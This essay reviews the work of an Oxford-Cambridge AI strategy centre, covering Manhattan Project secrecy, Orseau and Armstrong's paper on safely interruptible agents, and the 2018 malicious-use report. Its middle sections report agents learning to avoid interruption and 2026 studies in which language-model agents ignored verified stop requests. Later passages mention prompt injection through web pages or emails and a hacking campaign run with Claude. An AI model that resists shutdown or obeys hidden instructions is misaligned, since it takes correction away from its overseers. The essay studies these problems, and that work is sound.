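The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because he feared a bomb. After the discovery of fission, at least three other scientists had the same idea within about a week. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published articles in March and April 1939. A week after the second French article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. The case illustrates what Bostrom and two colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in which several people can each release a secret and the one least worried about the consequences decides for everybody.

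Szilard had more success with graphite. He convinced Fermi not to publish measurements that could have corrected the German mistake, and Ord thinks this probably kept Germany dependent on heavy water. But Soviet scientists published accurate figures in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed, which weakens the evidence that Fermi's secrecy mattered.

Attempts at secrecy could also reveal information. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from journals. In August 1945 the American government released a report on the project, then removed a sentence about a problem in reactors from the second version. The Soviets compared the two versions line by line and realised that the missing sentence was important.

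Spying did far more damage. Soviet agents obtained about 10,000 pages of material, which probably saved their programme a year or two. Ord concludes that even a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its main ideas within about two months to two years. An AI developer therefore could not count on finishing a powerful system first and making it safe afterwards, because its rivals would be close behind. This challenges Bostrom's view that a secretive leading developer might have time to pause.

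Ord's own dates suggest a longer lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, even though its spies had supplied a detailed design in 1945. It still had to find uranium and build reactors. With AI, the lead could be shorter or longer, depending on what is stolen. A thief who copies a finished model can run it immediately on suitable computers, but one who steals only the ideas must still pay to train a model.

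Ignorance of a rival can also be dangerous, although teams in the race model that Bostrom helped to develop are often safer if they know less about each other. By 1943 American scientists knew so little about the German programme that they feared an attack with radioactive poison and began to study such weapons themselves. They stopped after deciding that Germany was unlikely to try it. Ord thinks news about a rival usually speeds up a race if the rival is close and slows it down if not, so it is hard to say whether sharing such information would help overall.

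### What the scientists could change

The atomic scientists succeeded in getting a bomb built but had much less success in controlling its use. Szilard helped bring the idea to President Roosevelt in 1939. Once the project was under way, Roosevelt left policy to a small committee, and the scientists were told not to discuss it. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb before Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached President Truman.

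Ord is more hopeful about Bohr's plan for international control, which would have made the Soviet Union a partner. He writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt before Churchill rejected it. If so, Roosevelt had changed his mind by September 1944, when he and Churchill signed a note against the plan. Ord argues that the Allies would have lost little by it, since the Soviets already had spies in the project, but he accepts that the two leaders did not know this.

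Many of the scientists joined because they feared Germany would get a bomb first. Ord thinks this was reasonable at the time, though Germany had given the work low priority by 1942. The scientists' success then helped the Soviet Union, through its spies, to build a bomb sooner. He concludes that the scientists had a great deal of foresight and some notable successes, while "not obviously creating good effects overall".

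The scientists did take one extreme risk seriously. In 1942 Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. He and his colleagues did more calculations and concluded that this could not happen. But wartime secrecy prevented outsiders from checking the work, and the scientists had a strong reason to want a reassuring answer. Ord suggests that one group should have looked for the best arguments against going ahead and another should have repeated the analysis independently.

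He supports this with the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954, which was three times as powerful as predicted because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. That error is a good reason to want a second opinion, although it concerned a bomb's power rather than the atmosphere, and a single mistake cannot show how often such calculations fail. AI developers could follow the same advice by giving an independent team the time and access to argue against a release.

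### Where the comparison with AI fails

Ord acknowledged several differences between AI and the atomic bomb. The world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote, and AI is not a weapon, so he hoped it would not lead to the same kind of arms race. He also expected companies, and perhaps open academic projects, to do more of the work, instead of competing national programmes. He recommended studying other cases, such as radar, the space race, the sequencing of the human genome and the slow improvement of semiconductors.

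In one respect, AI may be most like semiconductors, because a company can sell an imperfect system and use the income to build a better one. The Manhattan Project needed a government willing to pay for years without a result, since an unfinished bomb was useless. It is also much harder to tell when an AI race is over. Everyone could recognise a nuclear explosion, but experts may disagree for years about whether a system is superintelligent.

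The largest difference between the bomb and AI is that a bomb has no goals. The scientists had to worry about who would use it, but not that it would deceive them or resist being dismantled. Apart from the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, Ord's history therefore has few lessons about losing control of the technology. It is more informative about secrecy, competition and politics, which were the SAIRC's main subjects.

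Ord stopped at the end of the war and left later attempts at international control for another study. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe examined those attempts for GovAI, covering 1944 to 1951 and focusing on the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes their main findings. They found that radical plans for control can attract wide support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that support may be partly cynical and may not last. They thought technical experts could be important if they understood politics, and found that governments mostly improvised instead of following a grand strategy.

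### The unfinished drafts

Three other strategy projects on Kumar's list seem never to have become published papers. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI had an early draft on warning shots, accidents serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. If an AI system shut down a country's banks for a week, governments might act to prevent something worse, or they might fix only the immediate fault.

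Anders Sandberg drafted a research agenda on information hazards. He and an intern, Fiona Furnari, also wrote a preliminary protocol for managing them in universities, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's summer 2016 update.

Snyder-Beattie, Niel Bowerman and Peter McIntyre spent several weeks exploring technology forecasting, particularly for blockchains, which are shared digital records that are very difficult to alter. Such records might, for instance, help AI developers make agreements that none of them could secretly change. The project led to a workshop on AI safety and blockchain in December 2016, whose guests included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

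One of the other drafts on the list did reach a journal, but it was about decision theory, not strategy. Kumar attributes the work to "Ben Livingston", presumably the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who left FHI in 2016. It led to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, written with Nate Soares of MIRI and published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. The work was meant to help with the control problem.

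## Technical research: agents that can be safely interrupted

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, was also about the control problem and attracted more attention than any other paper on Kumar's list. Orseau and Armstrong studied how an operator can stop a learning machine without teaching it to avoid the next stop. Most of the paper consists of proofs about simple learning algorithms. They presented it at the New York conference where Leike won his prize. Kumar reported hundreds of news articles about it, while FHI reported over one hundred. MIRI described the coverage as "often hyperbolic" in its newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute republished.

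### A robot that learns to stay indoors

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, so an operator who stops it halfway through a task changes the reward it receives and may change what it learns.

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which matters more to its owner. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort boxes, which its owner didn't intend.

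Staying indoors is harmless, but a robot could learn to disable its off switch by the same process. If interruptions increased its rewards, it could also learn to provoke them. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the rewards are correct, so their method does not help with a badly chosen goal like the one in Bostrom's paperclip example.

Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's memory is not a reliable solution. If an operator caught a robot every time it was about to fall, its memory would contain only the walks that went well, and it would estimate its chance of falling as zero. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent extra reward to make up for an interruption, but he and Orseau now tried a different approach.

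### Making the stop part of the agent

If a person carries the robot indoors, the robot observes this and can learn that going out leads to being carried back. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the button temporarily overrides the robot's choice of actions, so that the robot drives indoors by itself. The learning algorithm then receives the same data as if the robot had decided to go back.

The scheme has three parts. The first, *I*(*h*), is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the agent's history *h*. It could be 1 when the operator has sent a stop signal or the robot has reached the edge of a cliff. The second is the interruption policy, *π*<sup>INT</sup>, which is the behaviour that the button imposes, such as standing still. The third, *θ*<sub>t</sub>, limits the chance that an interruption takes effect at time *t*. If *π* is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action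 *a* is

*θ*<sub>t</sub>*I*(*h*) × *π*<sup>INT</sup>(*a*|*h*) + (1 − *θ*<sub>t</sub>*I*(*h*)) × *π*(*a*|*h*).

With *I* = 1 and *θ* = 0.9, the robot obeys the button nine times out of ten and otherwise follows its own policy. This is strange for a safety device, but the proofs depend on it because the robot also has to explore.

To define safe interruptibility, Orseau and Armstrong imagine that an agent learns while an operator keeps interrupting it. At each moment they compare what the agent's own policy would earn from then on with what the best policy would earn, supposing that nobody ever interrupts again. The agent is safely interruptible if the difference shrinks to zero:

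*V*\*(*h*) − *V*<sup>π</sup>(*h*) → 0.

This must hold for every *I* and *π*<sup>INT</sup>, with some schedule that raises *θ* towards 1. A weaker version requires only that the average difference over time shrink to zero. Put simply, the agent should learn to act as though each interruption were the last.

An agent that maximises its reward with the interruptions included can fail this test. Suppose a reward counts half as much with each step of delay. In one room, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step. It can also earn 1 by moving to a second room, where the button may force it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, the best plan earns 1 at every step and is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying put is worth 1.8. But if the button works at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. The agent therefore doesn't tamper with the button, but it avoids interruption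 by staying in the first room for ever, which is worth 0.2 less than the best plan.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. After receiving a reward *r* and arriving in a new state *s*′, Q-learning updates the entry as follows:

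*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max<sub>a′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *α* is the learning rate and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. The "max" means that Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next.

In the warehouse, suppose that carrying a box is worth 1, sorting is worth 0.6, going back in the rain is worth 0, and later rewards don't count. When the robot steps outside and the button sends it back, Q-learning still gives "go outside" a value of 1, because the robot could have carried a box. Sarsa updates that value toward 0 on rainy days and 1 on dry ones, so its estimate settles near 0.5. That is less than the value of sorting, so a robot using Sarsa stays inside.

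Sarsa needs only a small change. When the button forces an action, the modified algorithm draws another action from the agent's own policy and uses that one in the update. Orseau and Armstrong call this Safe Sarsa and prove that, like Q-learning, it is safely interruptible in the strong sense.

### What the proofs require

Both algorithms have to try every action in every state infinitely often, since otherwise a wrong estimate might never improve. A button that always worked could prevent this exploration. If it stopped the robot at the door every time, the robot would never learn what was outside.

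Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail occasionally, and less often over time. In one schedule, a robot that has visited a state *n* times explores there with probability 1/√*n*, and the button fails with probability 1/√*n*. The chance that both happen on the same visit is 1/*n*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot never completely stops exploring. If the chance fell as fast as 1/*n*², the sum would stay finite and exploration could end too soon.

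On this schedule the button fails 10% of the time after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. A designer can make failures a hundred times rarer from the start, but the robot will then learn more slowly about places where people often interrupt it. Deliberate failures would be unacceptable in a car's emergency brake, for example. The designer could make the button work every time, but would then lose the guarantee that the robot learns the best behaviour.

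The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume a finite number of states, bounded rewards, and learning rates that fall neither too quickly nor too slowly. The most restrictive assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proofs therefore don't cover accidents with permanent consequences, although preventing such accidents is one of the uses Orseau and Armstrong suggest for the button. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, with no limit on how long an agent might avoid interruptions before it learns not to.

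Orseau and Armstrong proved the weaker version for a much more capable agent, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but they offered it as a counterexample to the worry, raised by Bostrom and others, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The result shows that resistance is not inevitable, but it depends on treating the button as part of the agent. A real machine's button is also a physical object, and a system with an accurate picture of the world could discover it and work out what it does.

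An operator would also want more than indifference to the button. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes the problem as one part of corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let its makers correct their mistakes. A corrigible system would also tend to repair a broken off switch, which an indifferent system has no reason to do. An indifferent system would not prepare to be stopped, either. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that shuts down at two o'clock every morning and should leave its work in good order first. They thought this might need a completely different solution.

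They soon began a sequel about agents that cannot explore fully because of interruptions, and about operators who want to penalise bad behaviour. Other researchers extended the idea in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to several agents that learn together, where stopping one may affect what the others learn.

### Today's language-model agents

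The proofs do not apply to AI agents built on language models. These agents have no table of values, and developers usually train them with policy-gradient methods, which make whatever behaviour earned reward more likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which Leike co-wrote after moving to DeepMind, reports that such methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. An agent built on a language model also often receives a request to stop as text and must decide how to respond, whereas in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, pressing the button interrupts the agent without giving it a choice.

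In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven current models respond to such requests. They inserted six kinds of stop request at various points in recorded work sessions, mostly programming, and ran 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator. On average, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set, and no model complied in every scenario.

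Some models carried on even after confirming the signature, including in 61% of the failures in sessions recorded from real software developers. One model, told to stop because its budget was nearly used up, rushed to finish the repair. This problem differs from the warehouse robot's because nothing in the test taught the models to avoid interruptions. Their training had probably taught them to finish tasks.

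Signatures helped considerably. Claude Fable 5 ignored 23% of the stop requests on one set of tasks when it had no signatures to check, and none when it did. Without signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4%, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 false requests that the researchers had hidden in files.

Some apparent resistance may come from unclear instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which three leading models kept working through a shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A DeepMind team then told models exactly how to comply with a strengthened request to shut down, and the resistance disappeared. Biyani and colleagues found a similar problem in the developer sessions, where in nearly a fifth of the failures the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

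The original problem still arises when researchers train machines with human supervision. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could halt a system with an emergency stop, which ended the attempt. The system learned to avoid stops above all else, even when the researchers set the penalty for them to zero, because a stop cut off all later rewards. It also became much worse at its task. The researchers solved this by having the algorithm count the value of the state that followed the stop, as if the attempt had not ended. Like Safe Sarsa, this changes what the system learns from an interruption without making interruptions rarer.

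Newer methods try to change an agent's preferences. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues penalised agents for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time, to teach them not to prefer longer runs to shorter ones. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), researchers gave language models a modified goal under which they would accept correction. The models then stopped trying to avoid being shut down for cheating on programming tests.

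Orseau and Armstrong's engineering idea has lasted better than their theorems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build stop mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning, so that they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Such a mechanism still needs protection from agents that can tamper with it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites the 2016 paper as part of real progress on the problem of agents resisting shutdown, but concludes that researchers have not yet found a robust solution.

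### Leike's papers of 2016

Leike won his student prize for work he had done mainly before his months at the SAIRC. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that does not know what kind of world it is in. A standard Bayesian agent weighs all its hypotheses together and may never open a door it thinks could lead to disaster, even if the door is harmless. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again.

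Leike, Orseau and their co-authors proved that this agent's expected shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks to zero in a very wide range of environments. Armstrong helped to construct an example in which the agent still never stops making occasional mistakes. The method can also be slow. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, one of a hundred others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A sensible player would probably settle for 0.99, but Thompson sampling tries about fifty levers on average before it finds the best one.

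Leike and his co-authors also warned that their kind of optimality does not discourage an agent from walking into traps. Once an agent is in a trap it cannot escape, every action is equally bad and therefore counts as optimal. An agent that is optimal in this sense even has to explore every trap, in case one contains something valuable. So neither a guarantee that an agent will eventually behave well nor safe interruptibility guarantees safety.

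Leike wrote his other conference paper, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), with the MIRI researchers Taylor and Fallenstein. It covers how several agents can learn to predict each other. An agent can do this if it gives some probability to what the others will actually do, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This is difficult because the others are making predictions too.

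Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each assumes that the other will cooperate until some fixed date or until somebody cheats. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so both assumptions can be true. But if the players also consider tit for tat, in which a player copies the other's last move, the best reply may be a strategy that neither had considered. Before 2016, researchers knew how to avoid this problem only in small examples.

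Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided this problem with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program consults the oracle. Such a program could ask what it is about to do and then do the opposite, so the oracle answers questions like this at random. Using the oracle, they defined a set that includes every strategy a computer can follow and the best replies to them. They proved that agents using Thompson sampling will come very close to a Nash equilibrium, even if they start without knowing the rules of their game.

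A computer can approximate the oracle as closely as one likes, but nobody can tell when the approximation is good enough, so the result is purely theoretical. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction. The SAIRC can take little credit for either of Leike's results, since both conference papers list him at the Australian National University and both results appear in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

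A paper on human feedback belongs more clearly to Leike's time at Oxford. He was one of the four authors who presented the work at a workshop in 2016. The paper, *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), studies an agent that sees its reward only if it pays a fee. The fee represents the effort of having a person judge what the agent has done, or the expense of running a medical test. The agent earns its rewards whether or not it sees them, and tries to earn as much as possible after fees.

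In the simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown average rewards. The best plan is to accept a penalty for observing rewards for a while and then never observe them again, because information is less useful when there is less time left to use it. Calculating when to stop is hard. One more observation rarely changes which option the agent chooses, so an agent that considers only the next observation will stop too early.

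The fee also makes learning harder. In the worst case, losses over *n* rounds grow in proportion to *n*<sup>2/3</sup> instead of *n*<sup>1/2</sup>. If the number of rounds increases a millionfold, losses grow about 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Krueger and his co-authors proposed a rule that compares the cost of changing the agent's choice with the likely loss from settling on that choice now. In their tests, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it worked better across different fees.

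In tasks with several steps, they found that an agent should not pay to judge situations it cannot avoid, such as the opening position in chess. Their experiments were small, and in one of them an agent that never paid did remarkably well when the fee was high. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) continued the work at Oxford. FLI also supported the 2016 work, but through a separate grant to Leike's three co-authors.

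### DeepMind and the case for a technical fellow

FHI does not seem to have explained in detail why a centre for strategy needed a machine learning researcher. One good reason is that policy depends on how much a safety method burdens developers, and judging that requires technical knowledge. In the race model that Bostrom helped to develop, precautions always slow a team down. But Safe Sarsa changes only one term in an update rule, so a developer would have little reason to skip it even in a close race. A method that needed constant human feedback would be a much greater burden, and developers might agree to use it only if their rivals did too.

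A technical fellow could also work with the companies the SAIRC hoped to influence. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Leike and FHI researcher Owain Evans joined a project with Stanford, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain on how an agent behaves when its reward signal becomes rare or disappears because nobody is supervising it. Leike and Orseau were also studying how learning algorithms respond when their rewards change, which they called the Jekyll-and-Hyde problem.

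By the end of 2016, researchers from FHI and DeepMind were meeting every week and holding a monthly seminar on technical AI safety that alternated between Oxford and London. At the second seminar, which FHI hosted that summer or early autumn, Orseau gave an overview of his work on models of agents, and Evans led a discussion of a paper from Stuart Russell's group on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to work out what a person wants while helping them.

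These were working meetings between researchers, and nothing in FHI's accounts suggests that they gave FHI a say in DeepMind's decisions. But two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, promoted the paper on interruptions on Twitter, so the collaboration had the attention of the company's leaders. It also did not depend on Leike, the SAIRC's technical fellow, since Armstrong and Orseau had written that paper before FHI announced Leike's appointment, and a different donor funded Armstrong's post.

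## The 2017 workshop and report on malicious use of AI

The SAIRC held its joint workshop on misuse, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it and, over the next year, led the writing of a long report on how people might use AI to do deliberate harm. Oxford and Cambridge shared this work more evenly than anything else the centre did.

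### Two days in Oxford

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Navigating AI Safety* (2018), Avin explained how the workshop began. A few months before the workshop, he and Brundage had noticed that different specialists were studying automated hacking, autonomous weapons and political manipulation, but hardly anyone was asking what these dangers had in common. Computer security experts and AI researchers also had few ways of exchanging ideas.

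The report's appendix lists 36 participants. Eight gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as an affiliation and three gave CSER. The others included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI, researchers from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, and Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at a Washington think tank. FHI wrote that the chairs had also invited experts in counter-terrorism and law enforcement, but nobody on the list gave a police force or government department as an affiliation.

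The first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, which focused on little-explored risks. In the afternoon the participants split into groups to discuss possible attacks and then defences. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A smaller group returned on the second day, agreed that the subject needed a research agenda, and voted on which protective measures seemed useful and practical.

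In its review of 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) called the workshop the "joint Oxford-Cambridge February 2017 SAIRC workshop". Afterwards, FHI and CSER both named the organisers as FHI, CSER and CFI, without mentioning the SAIRC. This was reasonable, since CFI had helped, but someone reading only the later accounts would have no reason to connect the workshop with the 2015 grant.

### A year of writing

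The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk expected to turn the workshop's results into a research agenda "over the coming months", but this took a year. Brundage and Avin wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to other specialists. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) appeared on 21 February 2018. It had 100 pages and 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018), a summary for FLI's website.

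Only 16 of the report's authors are on the workshop's list of participants, and several were lawyers, political scientists or security experts, although Vice reported that "26 leading AI researchers" had met in Oxford. Seven authors worked at FHI, four at CSER and three at OpenAI. Those who joined after the workshop included two employees of the security company Endgame and Gregory Allen, who had co-written a Harvard study of AI and American national security.

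The report acknowledges that a grant from FLI supported the work "in part", but doesn't name the grant. FLI had also given separate money to at least one of the authors, Owain Evans. The SAIRC's grant is still by far the most likely source, because Brundage held the centre's policy fellowship and FHI had announced the workshop as a SAIRC event. The evidence that the SAIRC's grant funded this report is therefore stronger than it is for Bostrom's paper on openness or Armstrong's on interruptions, though other funders probably contributed.

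### Five years ahead, and no races

Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as anything people do with the intention of compromising the security of individuals, groups or a society. They considered only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that might plausibly exist within five years. They left out indirect dangers, such as mass unemployment, and dangers that can arise between people who mean no harm, such as races between developers. They still called such threats "real, important, and urgent".

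These limits are surprising for a centre with a long-term purpose. In his application, Bostrom had promised policies for the longer term and listed races among the research areas, but he had also mentioned "bad actors". In 2015, GiveWell had found that misuse was neglected. Avin likewise said that accidents were left out because good technical reports on them already existed, while he knew of nothing comparable on misuse. The short horizon presumably also made it easier to involve experts on drones and hacking, who could judge the next five years but not claims about superintelligence.

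In their conclusion, Brundage and colleagues suggested that very capable systems might eventually take so little expertise to use that anyone who obtained one could "just add [their] own goals". Solving the control problem would not prevent such misuse and might make it worse, since a system that reliably does what its user intends will also do what a criminal intends. Some of the measures they discussed, such as restricting access to powerful systems, would matter more as AI improved.

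Leaving out races was a limitation, because races and malicious use affect each other. A company hurrying to beat its rivals has less time to check how people might abuse its product. Avin also suggested in the podcast that limiting the spread of a capability might give competitors less reason to skimp on safety.

The publicity stated the report's time limit less carefully. In the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the report was about "the next five to ten years".

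### Why AI changes threats

Brundage and colleagues started from six properties of AI and worked out how each could change the threats that people face.

| Property of AI | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| It has both good and bad uses | A program that finds flaws in software | Banning the bad uses may also block good ones |
| It is efficient and easy to scale up | Face recognition on thousands of cameras | More attackers, attacks and targets |
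| It can exceed human ability | A convincing copy of somebody's voice | Attacks that most people could not carry out themselves |
| It gives its users anonymity and distance | A weapon that acts after its owner has left | More willingness to attack, and less chance of getting caught |
| It spreads quickly | Algorithms that others reproduce within weeks | More attackers |
| It has weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix | A road sign that a driverless car misreads | New ways to harm people who rely on AI |

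"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that existing threats would expand, mainly because attacks would become cheaper. An attack is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than the cost. Suppose a swindler spends £20 worth of time researching and writing each personalised message, and one message in fifty succeeds. This pays only if a victim can lose more than £1,000. If software does the same work for two pence, it pays to target anyone who can lose more than £1.

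They also expected new threats. Some would come from using AI for tasks that people cannot do by hand, such as choosing the path of every drone in a large swarm. Others would come from attacks on the victims' own AI systems. If a thousand robots run the same software, one trick might make them all fail at once, which is close to Bostrom's worry about developers copying the same design.

Finally, the typical attack would become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit a weakness in an AI system. Until then, fraudsters had to choose between sending a crude message to millions of people and a persuasive one to a few. Researchers at the security company ZeroFOX had already shown that a program could write tweets to suit each recipient's interests. Avin remembered that about 30% of recipients clicked on the link they were sent, far more than in ordinary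 mass fraud, though clicking is only the first step towards losing money.

The weakness of this reasoning is that the same properties also help defenders. A good spam filter, for example, is also easy to copy. Brundage and colleagues accepted this and limited their predictions to a world without adequate new defences. The properties alone do not determine who will gain overall, because that depends on costs and incentives, which vary by type of attack.

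### Digital, physical and political security

In the digital part of the report, the authors wrote that they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI as of early 2018, but 62% of those surveyed at a large security conference expected one within a year. The winning program in a 2016 American military contest for automated hacking did poorly against human experts. The authors were fairly hopeful about defences that one large company can provide for everybody, such as Google's spam filter. They worried more about people with old devices and organisations that could not afford good security. In one of their fictional scenarios, criminals use AI to spread ransomware, and the emergency measures against it break millions of devices.

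Physical security covers attacks with drones and other robots, and attacks that make driverless cars crash. Here the authors expected a growing gap between attack and defence. Anyone could buy a small drone, but equipment for stopping drones was so expensive that only places such as airports and military bases had much of it. Governments had the advantage of few manufacturers to regulate, since DJI alone had about 70% of the world market for consumer drones. Developed countries were also fairly good at restricting access to explosives.

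Political security covers surveillance, persuasion and deception. Authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens, but many could not afford to use it efficiently, and AI would lower the cost. In another fictional scenario, police confront an angry but harmless man because a computer has flagged him, and they justify this by citing the system's "99.9% accuracy". But in a country of ten million people with 100 real plotters, a system that wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent would accuse about 10,000 of them.

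The report also warned about forged videos, and pointed out that good forgeries would make it easier for guilty people to dismiss genuine recordings. In late 2017, while it was being written, pornographic videos with swapped faces began to spread online. Reddit and other websites tried to remove them, and the report said this had probably slowed their spread a little.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" does not decide whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run, and it acknowledges that many disagreements remained. But it says that protecting people from manipulation would probably be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. Avin said in the podcast that nobody can download a patch for human psychology.

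### Four recommendations and a research agenda

The first two recommendations were for policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and for researchers to take the harmful uses of their work seriously, including when they choose what to study. These were meant to break a vicious circle described at the workshop, in which officials who don't understand AI may write bad rules, and researchers who fear such rules may avoid the subject, leaving officials even less informed. The next two were to borrow good practice from fields with more experience of misuse, such as computer security, and to bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

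Few people would disagree with any of this, and it does not tell a government what to do. The authors said they did not want to make very specific proposals that might not be viable. The centre's largest policy report therefore still lacked the policies that Bostrom's application had promised. The report's four areas for further research are more informative.

Computer security was one subject of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report called for AI developers to make much more use of red teams, which attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and discussed whether researchers should report flaws in AI privately before publishing them. It also discussed chips that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model without first deleting the original, so that its owner could control how many copies existed. Many workshop participants doubted that anyone could mathematically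 prove a complex AI system safe.

Brundage and colleagues also discussed openness in research. Bostrom had asked whether it would bring competing developers closer together, while they asked whether it would help criminals and whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication. They suggested assessing the risks before publishing in sensitive areas, or sharing some results only with organisations that had good security. A developer could also let customers use a system over the internet without giving them the system itself, which would allow it to limit each customer's use and ban those who broke the rules.

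Under this last arrangement, an attacker can sometimes work out how a system behaves by asking it enough questions, and the company that runs it gains power over everyone else. Some workshop participants thought this concentration of power was the greatest danger from AI, but it fell outside the report's definition of malicious use. The report also warned companies not to use security as an excuse for keeping commercial secrets.

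The remaining two areas were a culture of responsibility among researchers, including ethics teaching and protection for whistleblowers, and new technical and legal defences. For example, hospitals might let researchers train a system on patient records that stay encrypted, and governments might monitor the hardware, data and talent that go into AI.

### How the forecasts fared

The five years covered by the forecasts ended in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of the best evidence dates from after that period, so it can support the direction of the forecasts but not their timing.

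The forecasts about hacking have held up well. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to hack about thirty organisations, with the model doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases. The attack supports keeping powerful systems on a company's own computers, since Anthropic could see what the group was doing and ban its accounts. But Anthropic did not prevent the attack, and a developer has no such control over a model that people can download. Anthropic was also confident about who was responsible, which is some evidence against the forecast that attacks would become harder to trace.

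The prediction about personal messages has also held up. In an experiment published in 2024, Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of people clicked on links in messages that AI had written for them individually, the same rate as for messages written by human experts. The rate for ordinary bulk messages was 12%.

Attackers have also begun to target their victims' own AI. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI assistant that reads them may follow them instead of its user's. Defenders have gained from AI too. In November 2024 Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

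Convincing video forgeries took a little longer than five years to appear. A fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender appeared in March 2022, but it was crude and fooled few people. In early 2024, about a year after the forecast period ended, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of colleagues.

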